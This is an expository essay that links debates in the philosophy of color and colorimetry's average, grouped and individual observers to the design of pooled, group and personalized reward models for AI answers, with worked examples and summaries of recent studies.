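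Changes in two factors can also cancel out. If the light becomes slightly brighter and your eyes adapt, the fruit may look exactly as it did before. But by Cohen's rule you now see a different fine-grained color, because both the light and the state of your eyes have changed. The rule therefore implies that things that look the same color almost never have the same fine-grained color.

Byrne and Hilbert object to the claim that we see very exact shades that rarely recur, though not to the idea that such shades exist. To represent a fine-grained color correctly, they argue, the visual system would have to track many factors that interact in complicated ways, and it usually cannot work out what most of them are. Cohen himself says that our thoughts have no access to many of these factors, and Byrne and Hilbert see no reason to think that vision has better access.

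It is also unclear what use these colors would be. Someone who learns that the best tomatoes have a slightly yellowish-green tint can use this knowledge only if the same tint appears again on another day, in another shop. Ratings of AI answers raise a similar difficulty. If a score applied only to Ruth's exact state of mind on one afternoon, nobody could use it to predict which answer she will want tomorrow.

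Byrne and Hilbert add that if vision did represent fine-grained colors, it would sometimes get them wrong. Suppose part of Brit's visual system misestimates the lamp's brightness. It might then represent the chip as unique green relative to a lamp that isn't there, when the chip isn't unique green relative to that lamp. Brit would then be wrong even about the fine-grained color. So although relationalism was meant to make it possible for Brit and Mitt both to be right, it can't guarantee that they are.

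Cohen's partial answer is that someone can see a property without seeing what it consists in. Something can look wet without looking covered in H₂O, although that is what being wet is. In the same way, Brit might see that the chip has a certain fine-grained color without her visual system representing the color's relation to the lamp, the background and the state of her eyes. This makes it easier to believe that she sees such a property, but it doesn't explain why her visual system would represent two different colors when everything looks the same to her.

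A relationalist could avoid part of the problem by treating fewer circumstances as different. The argument from variation gives us a reason to relativize colors only where something looks different. If a brighter lamp and a change in Brit's eyes cancel out, so that everything she might look at would look the same as before, the two situations could count as the same circumstances, and colors would recur more often. But this requires a way to tell whether things look the same on two occasions, or to two people, and Cohen doesn't want his theory to depend on a particular account of what makes two experiences the same.

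### Brit and Mitt in ordinary conversation

Coarse-grained colors do recur, but applying them to the original example creates a problem. On Cohen's account, when Brit says in an ordinary conversation that the chip is unique green, she means that it is unique green for normal perceivers in normal circumstances. Normal perceivers disagree about unique green, so nothing is unique green for all of them. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that what Brit says is false, as is what Mitt says, for the same reason. Although Cohen's theory was meant to make both of them right, it implies that at least what they say and believe is false.

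Cohen can soften this result with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed that listeners adjust their standards so that what other people say can be true. Suppose that, in the same conversation, John says a lemon is pure yellow and Jane says it is greenish yellow. For John's remark, the group of relevant perceivers may narrow to people who see exactly as he does, and for Jane's, to people who see exactly as she does. The two remarks can then both be true.

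Byrne and Hilbert reply that this won't help a third person who describes the case. If someone says in an ordinary conversation that the chip looks unique green to Brit but isn't unique green, the statement is already true on Cohen's account, so nothing prompts the listeners to adjust their standards.

The adjustment also makes it hard to explain why John and Jane disagree when they talk to each other. If John is speaking only about people who see as he does, Jane has no reason to contradict him, yet she thinks he is wrong about the lemon. And if standards can narrow so easily, it is hard to see why they don't narrow for the two people looking at the raspberry, who Cohen says really disagree. He needs a rule for when standards shift, but he admits that he has no complete theory of how context works. He adds, fairly, that philosophers who study words like "tall" and "nearby" don't have one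 either.

Cohen later changed his mind about the aim of his account of color words. Byrne and Hilbert report that in 2015 he described it as a deliberate revision, a proposal to connect the words to the properties that relationalists believe in. This protects him from objections about what people ordinarily mean, but Byrne and Hilbert point out that he still has to say what color words mean now.

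Cohen can fall back on the claim that Brit's and Mitt's visual systems are both right, whatever Brit and Mitt say to each other. His argument was about vision, so this would be enough to save its conclusion. Byrne and Hilbert answer that fine-grained colors hardly deserve to be called colors, because nobody ordinarily talks about them or believes that things have them. If they are right, Cohen's account lets Brit and Mitt both be right only about something other than the chip's color.

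### Relativism

Some philosophers want to keep a single property of being unique green and still count both viewers as right. Relativists about color hold that the chip has this property relative to Brit and lacks it relative to Mitt. Andy Egan developed the idea without committing himself to it, and Berit Brogaard defends it. The difference from relationalism is easier to see with time. "It is noon in London" and "it is noon in New York" are two different claims, each simply true or false, and relationalists treat colors like this. Relativists treat "the chip is unique green" more like the bare claim "it is noon", which is true relative to London and false relative to New York. (Cohen uses the word "relativism" more broadly, so that it also covers views like Jackson and McLaughlin's.)

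Relativism is attractive because it allows that Brit and Mitt are talking about the same property. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that truth can be relative in this way, and they think most of their objections to relationalism also apply to relativism. When Brit and Mitt agree that the chip is green, what they say seems simply true, not true relative to somebody. It also isn't clear that relativists can count both viewers as right, since Brit sees the chip correctly relative to herself but not relative to Mitt. To say that Brit sees correctly, a relativist has to explain why we should assess her from her own standpoint.

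### What it is to look red

Cohen explains being red for Brit in terms of looking red to Brit, so the word "red" appears in its own explanation. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman raised a well-known objection to theories of this kind. If being red is being disposed to look red, then looking red is looking disposed to look red, which in turn is looking disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on forever. The explanation would never reach anything that distinguishes looking red from looking blue.

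Cohen answers that, as the example of wetness shows, we can't simply replace a word after "looks" with a description of what it stands for. A tomato can look red without looking disposed to do anything, so the series never starts. He also denies that the explanation is useless to someone trying to understand it. People with normal sight know what it is like for things to look red, and can tell this apart from looking green, before they hear any theory of color. They can use this knowledge to understand what he means by "red for Brit."

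Byrne and Hilbert raise a different objection. Suppose someone said that a bush is poisonous to Brandy if it is disposed to look poisonous to her. If things are only ever poisonous to someone, we would have to ask what the second "poisonous" means. The same question arises for "red" in "looks red to Brit." If it is the ordinary word, it stands for a coarse-grained color, which is itself a relation to viewers that needs explaining. If it stands for the fine-grained color, Cohen's explanation of that color is circular.

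Cohen then says that something looks red to Brit if her looking at it causes her, in the appropriate way, to have an experience of red. He describes this experience, using the word "red" again, as the type of mental state that red things typically cause in people who attend to them. He deliberately leaves open what makes these states one type, so that his theory is compatible with different answers, such as a shared kind of brain activity, a distinctive feel, or a way of representing the world. Byrne and Hilbert think the obvious candidate is the state of having something look red to you, which is what Cohen set out to explain. Unless there is another candidate, "red for *S* in *C*" may not stand for anything.

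Cohen could escape the circle by choosing one of the options. If experiences of red share a type of brain activity, a scientist could in principle identify them without using color words. But people's brains differ, so someone would have to say how similar two brain states must be to count as the same experience. If the experiences share a feel, Cutter's problem returns, because nobody can check whether Brit's experience feels the same as Mitt's. Byrne and Hilbert also lack a complete theory of experience, but they need one only to find out which reflectances are unique green, while Cohen needs one to say what it is for the chip to be unique green for Brit.

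## Average, grouped and individual observers in color measurement

A company that prints its logo on paper and also shows it on a screen needs to know whether the two will match, although its customers differ in their color vision. Philosophers can leave open whose vision counts, but the company has to choose an observer for its calculations. For almost a century, industry has mostly used an average observer. Color scientists have since developed models of individual observers and small sets of typical observers, and they have measured how well the average observer works on its own.

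### The standard observers

In the 1920s, W. David Wright tested ten people and John Guild tested seven. Each person looked at a small disc of light split down the middle. One half showed a light of a single wavelength, and the person adjusted a red, a green and a blue light in the other half until the halves looked the same. Often no mixture matched, so the experimenter added one of the three lights to the test light instead and counted it as a negative amount.

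The International Commission on Illumination, known by its French initials CIE, combined the results in 1931 to create the Standard Observer. This is a set of three curves, called color-matching functions, which the CIE rearranged so that they had no negative values. If *S*(λ) is the power of a light at each wavelength, the first curve gives the number

*X* = ∫ *S*(λ) *x̄*(λ) dλ

and the other two curves give *Y* and *Z* in the same way. Two lights match for the Standard Observer if all three numbers are equal. Tests with single wavelengths are enough for this, because matches add up. If light A matches B and C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together, at least approximately.

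The 1931 curves are known to be inaccurate for blues and violets. Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024), in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions*, explain that the CIE incorporated an older brightness standard that understates the eye's sensitivity to short wavelengths. Other researchers published corrected versions, but the CIE never made them a standard, and the originals are probably still the most widely used.

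Wright and Guild's disc covered two degrees of the visual field, about as much as a coin 18 millimeters wide seen from half a meter away. A larger patch also stimulates parts of the retina that have less of the yellow pigment found at the center, so matching it can require a different mixture. In 1964 the CIE added a second standard observer, for ten-degree fields, based largely on matches by 49 people.

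A CIE model from 2006 calculates the curves from the physiology of the eye, and takes the size of the field and the observer's age as inputs. Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), in *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, give its formula for the peak density of the yellow pigment in a field of *v* degrees:

*D* = 0.485 e^(−*v*/6.132)

A pigment of density *D* lets through a fraction 10^(−*D*) of the light. For a two-degree field, *D* is 0.35, so the pigment lets through 45 percent of the light at the wavelength it absorbs most. For a ten-degree field, it lets through 80 percent. The same person therefore needs different curves for small and large fields, such as a postage stamp and a poster.

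In the model, the lens also becomes denser with age. The age-dependent part of its density roughly doubles between ages 20 and 60, then grows faster. All 40-year-olds have the same lens in the model, although age explains only about half of the variation between real lenses.

### A match that fails for one person

Suppose a screen makes yellow from a narrow band of green light at 540 nanometers and a narrow band of red at 620, and the yellow has to match a pure light of 580 nanometers. Brit's eyes are exactly average. Mitt's L cones respond to wavelengths 5 nanometers shorter than hers do, which is a realistic difference because common genetic variants of the L pigment differ by 2 to 7 nanometers. For Brit, the table uses the average observer's sensitivities from *Reducing the CIE colorimetric matching failure on wide color gamut displays* (Ko, Kwak and colleagues, 2023). For Mitt, it shifts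 the L curve. The S cones hardly respond to these lights, so the example ignores them.

| Light | Brit's L cones | Mitt's L cones | M cones (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 nm | 3.75 | 3.94 | 5.24 |
| 580 nm | 4.14 | 4.04 | 3.05 |
| 620 nm | 2.38 | 2.07 | 0.48 |

For Brit, a mixture of 0.495 units of the green light and 0.958 of the red matches one unit of the pure yellow. Her L cones' response to the mixture is 0.495 × 3.75 + 0.958 × 2.38, or 4.14, and the same calculation for her M cones gives 3.05. These values equal her responses to the pure yellow. Mitt's M cones also respond equally to the two lights, but his L cones respond between 2 and 3 percent less to the mixture. The mixture looks slightly greener to him than the pure yellow, and he would have to turn up the red to make them match.

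Color scientists call this observer metamerism. It is worse with narrow bands because a person's response to each band depends on their sensitivity at practically one wavelength. With broad bands, Mitt's cones would respond more than Brit's to some of the wavelengths and less to others, and the differences would partly cancel. Manufacturers still like narrow bands because they produce more saturated colors.

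In *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* (2023), Trumpy, Andersen and colleagues calculated that replacing xenon lamps with lasers in cinemas increases disagreement between viewers. Averaged over all the colors a projector can show, the increase was about a third using data from 151 people and about half using older data from 51. Whites and light grays were especially prone to disagreement. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Metameric Observers*, Fairchild and Heckaman found that some mismatches could be large enough for people to call the two colors by different names.

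Narrow bands don't have to be worse if their wavelengths are chosen carefully. In *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*, Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) describe a device that can produce the same color from many combinations of narrow bands. They simulated how far the color each person sees would be from the intended one, in units called ΔE00, where a difference of about 1 is just visible. For one yellow, bands chosen for fine control gave an average error of 3.97 and a maximum of 12.43. An ordinary broad-band display gave 1.22 and 4.60, while four narrow bands chosen to reduce disagreement between people gave 0.64 and 1.91. They chose these four bands using half of a group of 151 people and tested them in simulation on the other half. Nobody has yet tried these settings on real viewers.

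### Errors that everyone shares

When a standard observer predicts a match but a person sees a mismatch, the person may be unusual, or the standard may represent average vision poorly. Ko and colleagues' measurements distinguish between these explanations. Nine people adjusted the color on one display until it matched another, using various pairs of seven displays. For white on a liquid crystal display (LCD) and a laser projector, their matches were on average 18.5 units from the color that the 1964 standard observer predicted, but only 4.4 units from the group's average match. When the two whites were equal according to the standard, everyone saw the laser's white as greener.

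Most of that error was therefore shared across observers, so a better average could remove it without any information about individuals. Ko and colleagues tested this by comparing several sets of curves, applying each set to everybody. The errors below are in ΔE00.

| Curves | Average over all display pairs | LCD and laser projector, all colors |
|---|---|---|
| CIE 1931 | 6.96 | 21.49 |
| CIE 2006, set for two degrees | 6.63 | 20.69 |
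| CIE 1964 | 5.75 | 13.99 |
| Best of ten ready-made observer types | 4.86 | 14.21 |
| New average fitted to the matches | 3.62 | 5.60 |

The comparison puts the 2006 model at a disadvantage, because the laser images covered 26 degrees and the model was set for two degrees. It also favors the new average, because Ko and colleagues tested it on the same matches they used to fit it. But in a second experiment with 14 people, half of them new, images based on some of the new curves looked closer to the original than images based on the 1931 or 2006 curves.

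Across all the experiments, individual matches were 2.27 units from the group's average, so even a perfect average would leave errors of roughly that size for these nine people. Personal curves could remove some of this error, but not the part caused by people's own inconsistency, since they still missed by 0.98 units when the two displays were identical.

### Models of individuals and groups

Asano, Fairchild and Blondé's model keeps age and field size and adds eight numbers for each person: the densities of the lens and the yellow pigment, and the density and peak wavelength of each of the three cone pigments. The researchers took the typical variation in each number from earlier studies. The simulated people differed too much, probably because the published figures included measurement errors, so the researchers halved the variation in the cone pigments.

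With these changes, the model predicted the spread of people's matches in three other datasets to within 5, 15 and 22 percent. In two of them, the simulated and real variation still showed statistically significant differences in most of the measurements. The model therefore gives a good rough estimate of how much people differ, but it can't describe a particular person without that person's matches.

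Relative to how much people differ from one another, each person's color matches are much more consistent than their choices of unique hues. In data that Asano and colleagues used, one person's repeated matches varied by about 1.4 units and different people's matches by about 6.5. For Bosten and Lawrance-Owen's unique green, the figures were 7 and 12 degrees. We can therefore learn more from a short test about how someone matches colors than about which green looks pure to them. In *Observer Variability in Color Image Matching on a LCD monitor* (Asano, Fairchild and colleagues, 2014), 28 people matched images on a monitor and a laser projector, and each person's match differed significantly from other people's.

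Sarkar and colleagues proposed a compromise between the average and the individual observer, sorting people into a small number of types, each with its own curves. Asano and Fairchild (2020), in *Categorical observers for metamerism*, combined this idea with the individual model and a method for grouping similar observers. The number of types needed depends on the light as well as the observers. Asano and Fairchild concluded that ten are enough for personalized imaging in general, but that predicting individuals' matches on a laser projector can take as many as 50.

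Recent work on personal calibration has found modest gains. *Improving Softproofing Performance with Observer specific Colour Matching Functions* (2025), by Chris Bai, a color scientist at the monitor manufacturer BenQ, examines soft proofing, which means checking on a screen how a print will look. Using observer-specific curves in the calculation reduced the average difference between prints and an LED monitor from 3.79 to 3.16 units. The largest difference fell from 6.81 to 6.46, just below the permitted limit of 6.5. An older type of monitor with fluorescent lamps had an average difference of 2.72 and a maximum of 5.81 without this correction, so changing the lamps helped more in this test than correcting for the observer.

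*How Individual CMFs can Improve Soft-proofing* (Bai, 2025) also describes an experiment in which eight people got a better match between a monitor and a projector after a personal correction. The correction replaces *X*, *Y* and *Z* with weighted sums of all three. Two lights with equal values will still have equal values after any such correction, so it can change which lights count as matching only if it is applied to just one of the devices. It therefore adjusts one screen for one person and doesn't describe that person's eyes in general. Ko and colleagues found that a correction of this kind lowered the average error to 4.80, but raised it from 0.98 to 5.31 when both displays were the same.

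Bai (2026) used visual matches by 45 people to form three groups, each with its own curves. All the participants were between 25 and 45 years old, so the groups may not suit older people.

### What it costs to measure someone

Measuring a person's curves directly takes special equipment and a lot of patience. In *Modeling spectral filtering effects on color-matching functions* (Ragoo, Farup and colleagues, 2025), two observers matched lights at 33 wavelengths, at least three times each, which makes about a hundred matches per person before any change in conditions. In *A multi‐primary trichromator to derive individual color matching functions and cone spectral sensitivities*, Shi and colleagues used 11 matches at each of two field sizes, each done five times, for a total of 110.

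A model of the eye can make it quicker to measure a person's color matching, because a few matches may be enough to estimate the model's unknown parameters. *Investigation of observer variability using a new method for determining color matching* describes a method that needs as few as five matches and takes an inexperienced person about 30 minutes. This shortcut depends on the model correctly describing how eyes can differ, since five matches can't reveal a difference that the model leaves out.

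Ragoo and colleagues suggest representing each person by a single colored filter in front of an average eye. To test this, they put a purple filter in front of their two observers and tried to work out its properties from the matches alone. The calculation succeeded in the middle of the spectrum but failed at both ends, where the lights were dim. They then compared two groups with average ages of 30 and 49, and found that a yellow filter accounted for most of the difference between the groups' curves, which makes sense because lenses yellow with age. However, a filter can't represent Mitt's shifted L cones exactly, because it changes the light reaching all of his cones.

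Personal curves also suit only personal screens, such as a monitor or a headset, and not a cinema, as Trumpy and colleagues point out. Everyone in a cinema watches the same picture, so the remaining options there are a better average or lights whose color people disagree about less. An AI answer, like the picture on a headset, usually goes to one user.

### Matching and appearance

These standards and models predict only color matches. Brit could use perfect personal curves to predict which print would match her screen, but not whether either would look unique green to her.

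Two people with different numbers of cones could agree about every color match and still choose different chips as unique green. Suppose Brit has *a* times as many L cones as Mitt, and their eyes are otherwise identical. If two lights produce equal responses *L*₁ and *L*₂ in each of Mitt's L cones, then *a* *L*₁ and *a* *L*₂ are also equal, so Brit accepts exactly the same matches as Mitt. But Schmidt and colleagues found that unique green depends strongly on the ratio of L to M cones, which differs between Brit and Mitt.

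In *Compensation for Individual Differences in Color Perception in Color Reproduction*, Simoncelli and Webster (2024) try to correct for appearance instead. They measure the hues a person sees, without special equipment, and adjust images to compensate for differences between people. This can conflict with calibration for matching. If software changed the greens on Brit's screen so that they looked to her as they look to Mitt, her screen would no longer match her prints.

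Disagreement about matches is also a problem for theories of color. Jakab allowed that people could be wrong when comparing two colors, but Mitt and Brit disagree about a comparison without either having made a careless mistake. On Byrne and Hilbert's view, one of them is still wrong about the two yellows, while on Cohen's both can be right.

Cohen regards standard observers as conventions that can be useful for particular purposes without revealing an object's one true color. This fits well with the CIE's practice of keeping one standard for small fields and another for large ones. A printer who switches between them doesn't conclude that the ink has changed color. Byrne and Hilbert can also accept that the standards are conventions. But a conventional standard still needs correcting if it predicts that two whites will match and all nine people in the room see one as greener, whatever the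 true color of either white may be.

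## Reward models for one user, a group or everyone

Color scientists can model an average observer, a few types of observer or an individual, and developers of reward models have the same choice. A pooled reward model resembles the CIE's Standard Observer, group models resemble Asano and Fairchild's observer types, and a personal model resembles one person's color-matching functions.

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score that a pooled reward model gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*. In the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues set it out, the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

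*P*(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give about 73, 88 and 95 percent.

Nothing in this formula stands for the rater, so a personal reward model adds the user *u*:

*P*(*y*₁ over *y*₂ for *u*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁, *u*) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂, *u*))

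The model can now score the short answer higher for Ruth and the long one higher for Omar. A group model replaces *u* with the user's group. The added *u* corresponds to the *S* in Cohen's "red for *S* in *C*", and the prompt is part of *C*.

### Three answers and two kinds of rater

Suppose a company has three answers to one prompt and two kinds of rater, who value the answers like this:

| Raters | A | B | C |
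|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each rater chooses between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values. Raters of the first kind value A one point above B, so they choose A 73 percent of the time. Raters of the second kind value B two points above A and choose A only 12 percent of the time. The company doesn't know who is who and sees only the combined rate:

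0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.486

A therefore beats B in 49 percent of comparisons. The same calculation gives 64 percent for B over C and 59 percent for A over C. If the company collects equally many votes on each pair and sets C's score to zero, the best-fitting pooled model gives A about 0.41 and B about 0.51, so B ranks first even though it is nobody's favorite.

B is still a sensible choice if everyone has to get the same answer. Its average value is 2, compared with 1.8 for A and 1.2 for C, assuming that a point means the same to both kinds of rater. But if the company could give each user their favorite answer, the average would be 3.

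The pooled scores also make A and B look almost equally good, although everyone clearly prefers one to the other. The votes show only a faint sign of this. If all raters had the same values, the first two rates would imply that A beats C 62 percent of the time. The actual rate is 59 percent, but a three-point difference is easy to miss in real data.

Personal scores help only if the company can tell its users apart. Let *p* be the probability that a new user is of the first kind. On average, A is worth 3*p* to this user and C is worth 3(1 − *p*), while B is worth 2 to either kind. B is the best choice unless *p* is above two thirds or below one third. At first *p* is 0.6, so the company should serve B. But if it asks the user to choose between A and C, either reply makes it at least 93 percent sure which kind of user this is. Serving what that kind likes best raises the average value from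 2 to 2.86. The gain depends on the question, since asking about A and B instead would raise the average only to 2.37.

### Models for groups

Sometimes developers know which group each rater belongs to, and *PAFO* (2026) describes a method for this case. Developers first train a reward model on everyone's choices, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences. They then continue training it on the minority's choices alone. The minority's model can therefore reuse what the groups have in common, which helps because there is less data about the minority.

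If nobody knows which groups the raters belong to, developers can look for groups in the raters' choices. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) studied 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a language model to predict the choices, and in training it learned a list of 16 numbers for each person. They then sorted the people into two groups, putting those with similar numbers together, and trained a reward model for each.

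The pooled model predicted 52.1 percent of the choices set aside for testing, and the two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent, where random guessing would get 50 percent. A gain of about one point, from a single division of 21 people, is weak evidence that the groups reflect real differences in taste, and Shashidhar and colleagues call their work preliminary.

Group reward models work best when people fall into a few clear types, as they do in whether they can taste the bitter powder PTC. If users differ in many unrelated ways, as people do in how they see hues, a few groups will miss most of the differences. Ten independent yes-or-no tastes, such as liking tables or disliking emoji, would divide people into 1,024 possible groups, but a developer could describe each user with ten numbers.

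### Shared features with personal weights

The idea of describing each user with a few numbers is the basis of a method that Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) present in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. The reward model scores each answer on several features, which are the same for everyone, and each user has a personal weight for each feature. With *J* features, the score for user *u* is

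*r*(*x*, *y*, *u*) = λ₁(*u*) φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + λ_*J*(*u*) φ_*J*(*x*, *y*)

Here φ₁ to φ_*J* are the features and λ₁ to λ_*J* are the weights. Suppose the features are brevity and explanation. The short answer about the landlord scores 2 for brevity and 0.5 for explanation, and the long answer scores 0 and 2.5. If Ruth's weights are 1 and 0.5, the short answer is worth 2.25 to her and the long one 1.25. If Omar's weights are 0.5 and 1, the values are 1.5 and 2.5. Each would choose their preferred answer 73 percent of the time.

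In the actual method, the developers derive the features from the raters' choices rather than naming them in advance. They start with a table of these choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. They use a standard technique from linear algebra to find a few patterns that roughly reproduce the table. Starting from these patterns, they train a neural network to compute the features of any answer, while also adjusting each rater's weights. Many combinations of features and weights fit the choices equally well, so the developers also penalize large weights to keep the training stable.

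For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. The system shows the user two answers at a time and asks which is better, each time picking a pair for which its prediction is most uncertain, as with the question about A and C. After 10 to 20 questions, it can estimate the weights and use them to guide the language model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues report that in simulations the method overtook a pooled model after five choices by a new user. In a test with real people, participants preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67 percent of the time. Some of that advantage could come from features that nearly everyone likes, since this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights.

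The method needs fewer questions for the same reason that five color matches can be enough to fit a model of someone's eyes. Most of the structure comes from other people, so the new person supplies only a few numbers. The method also shares the color model's weakness, in that no set of weights can represent a user's preference for something, such as gentle wording, if no feature corresponds to it.

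A user's weights also remain uncertain after only a few answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for estimating one set of weights without recording how reliable the estimate is. In the A, B, C example, a company that was only 60 percent sure a user was of the first kind would do better to serve B than to act on its best guess.

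Developers may not even need to know which rater made which choice. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the preferred and the rejected option in each anonymous comparison and find the main directions in which these differences vary. They then ask a new user some questions and give the most weight to the directions that best predict the user's answers. They tested this method on simulated driving and robot tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work for written answers.

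### Learning from a user's earlier choices

The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to put some of the user's earlier choices in its prompt, each showing which answer the user preferred. Many language models can pick up a pattern from such examples, an ability called in-context learning.

These models may not learn the right pattern from the examples. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to use such examples, then swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described a user with the opposite tastes. Even so, 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the examples in some way, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 48 percent to 97 percent in one case. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as recognizing a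 user by the questions they had asked, which is little help with new questions.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that, for some users outside the training data, a much simplified language model's predictions stay wrong however many examples it sees in context. This is because choices depend on a user's weights in a nonlinear way, and the model can only apply one fixed linear correction to them. Adding the time a user took over each choice removes the error, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

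Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough for this kind of learning, but their proof doesn't support such a general claim because the limit comes from their simplified model. Given enough varied choices, ordinary logistic regression can recover a user's weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues' method relies on this. The suggestion about response times could still be useful.

Wang and colleagues' own solution is test-time training, which changes the reward model itself for each user. It works in four steps:

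1. The model reads an answer that the user chose and one that the user rejected, and represents them as two lists of numbers, *k*⁺ and *k*⁻.
2. It adjusts a small part of its own weights, *W*, so that answers resembling *k*⁺ will get higher scores and answers resembling *k*⁻ will get lower ones.
3. It repeats this for each of the user's earlier choices.
4. It scores new answers with the adjusted weights and no longer needs the examples in its prompt.

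The adjustment in the second step is

*W* → *W* + η *v* (*k*⁺ − *k*⁻)ᵀ

where *v* is a direction associated with higher scores and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the adjustment, so it must push the scores the opposite way. In the experiment, swapping them changed 78 percent of the correct predictions, compared with 14 percent for in-context learning.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on three datasets, using the same small language model each time. The table gives the percentage of choices that some of the methods predicted correctly.

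| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Summary of each user as a list of numbers (VPL) | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Shared reward functions with personal weights (MRM) | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The users in these datasets are artificial. For example, each PersonalLLM user is a different combination of existing reward models. A method with shared features and personal weights can recover this structure, but real people's preferences may not be so neat. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters. A larger model might make better use of examples in its prompt, though a second model with a billion parameters gave broadly similar results.

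### Results for real users

Pooled models do better with real people than with these artificial users. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model trained on choices from PRISM correctly predicted 64 percent of the choices of 278 people who weren't in the training data. People evidently agree about many answers, and a personal model has to predict their choices better than this shared taste does.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. They took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each asked by a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted in an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the points on the list and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But on a five-point scale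 for meeting the user's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

The best result on any of the three topics was 75.9 percent, by Gemini-3-Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The models had no information about the user in the main test, so this figure measures how often general good sense was enough to pick the right answer, though Ma and colleagues present it as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization. General good sense was sometimes enough because some users wanted what most people would want, and because the answers that ignored the user's wishes also got somewhat lower marks for helpfulness, 4.3 to 4.6 instead of about 4.9.

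Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier posts to the prompt. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when they first trained a separate model to predict from those posts what the user wanted. Given the user's actual list of what they wanted, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 98 to 99 percent of the time. The hard part is therefore finding out what someone wants. Newer models may be better at this, as Ma and colleagues tested systems available by early 2026.

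Part of the gap between 76 and 98 percent may be impossible to close, because each list belongs to one question and someone's earlier posts may not reveal what they want this time.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate how much users would gain from personalization. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. They fit a statistical model in which votes depend on each answer's accuracy and style, the prompt, the AI model that wrote the answer and differences in users' tastes. The average user cared most about accuracy and slightly liked tables, but 42 percent of users preferred answers without tables and 46 percent disliked emoji.

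Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with these tastes and compared ways of choosing among ten AI models. The baseline gave everyone answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Choosing the best answer to each prompt for the average user beat the baseline 54 percent of the time. Giving each user one favorite model for every prompt beat it 55 percent of the time, and choosing the best answer for each user and prompt beat it 65 percent of the time. The 65 percent figure assumes that the system knows the user's tastes perfectly. When the system had to learn them from simulated choices, it closed 29 percent of the gap in value between the average user's best answer and the individual user's best answer after 10 choices, and 58 percent after 40.

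Developers can get a similar benefit without choosing among models. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into instructions such as "be concise" and added them to Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt. The answers beat the baseline 68 percent of the time for the intended user, but were no better than ordinary answers for anyone else. Links accounted for 42 percent of the gain, and a link raises an answer's score in the statistical model whether or not it works.

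The win rates are predictions from the same statistical model that Fradkin and colleagues used to create the users, not counts of votes by new people, so they are only as reliable as that model.

### Color theories as targets for a reward model

A reward model's target is whatever its scores are supposed to match. The main views on color suggest four different targets, and the votes on A, B and C are consistent with all of them.

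If quality is like reflectance, the three answers have one correct order, but pooling the votes won't necessarily reveal it. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C. Then 60 percent of the raters have it right, yet the pooled model puts B first. More votes wouldn't help, because the other raters all make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out. The company would need better evidence, such as an expert's check of the answers.

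On this view, a personal model would learn each user's mistakes along with everything else. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of users give no weight to accuracy, though this figure depends partly on their model's assumptions. When their simulated system chose an AI model for each user and prompt, its choices had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing lower-scoring models may make answers worse if quality is the same for every user, but if quality depends on the user, a less capable model can give a particular person a better answer.

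A dispositionalist's target depends on who the standard rater is. A comes first if that rater is a typical member of the majority, but B comes first if it is an average of everyone, a composite with tastes that no actual rater has. A company can also set a standard by convention, as the CIE did. For instance, it could decide that legal answers should suit an adult without legal training who has ten minutes to read. Raters would then have to judge what such a person needs and set their own preferences aside.

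An eliminativist would model the approvals themselves. A perfect model would reproduce the rates of 49, 64 and 59 percent. A pooled Bradley-Terry model can't do this exactly, because no three scores fit all three rates. An eliminativist might well build a personal model too, because it predicts each user's choices better. But the company couldn't learn from these predictions which answer it ought to serve.

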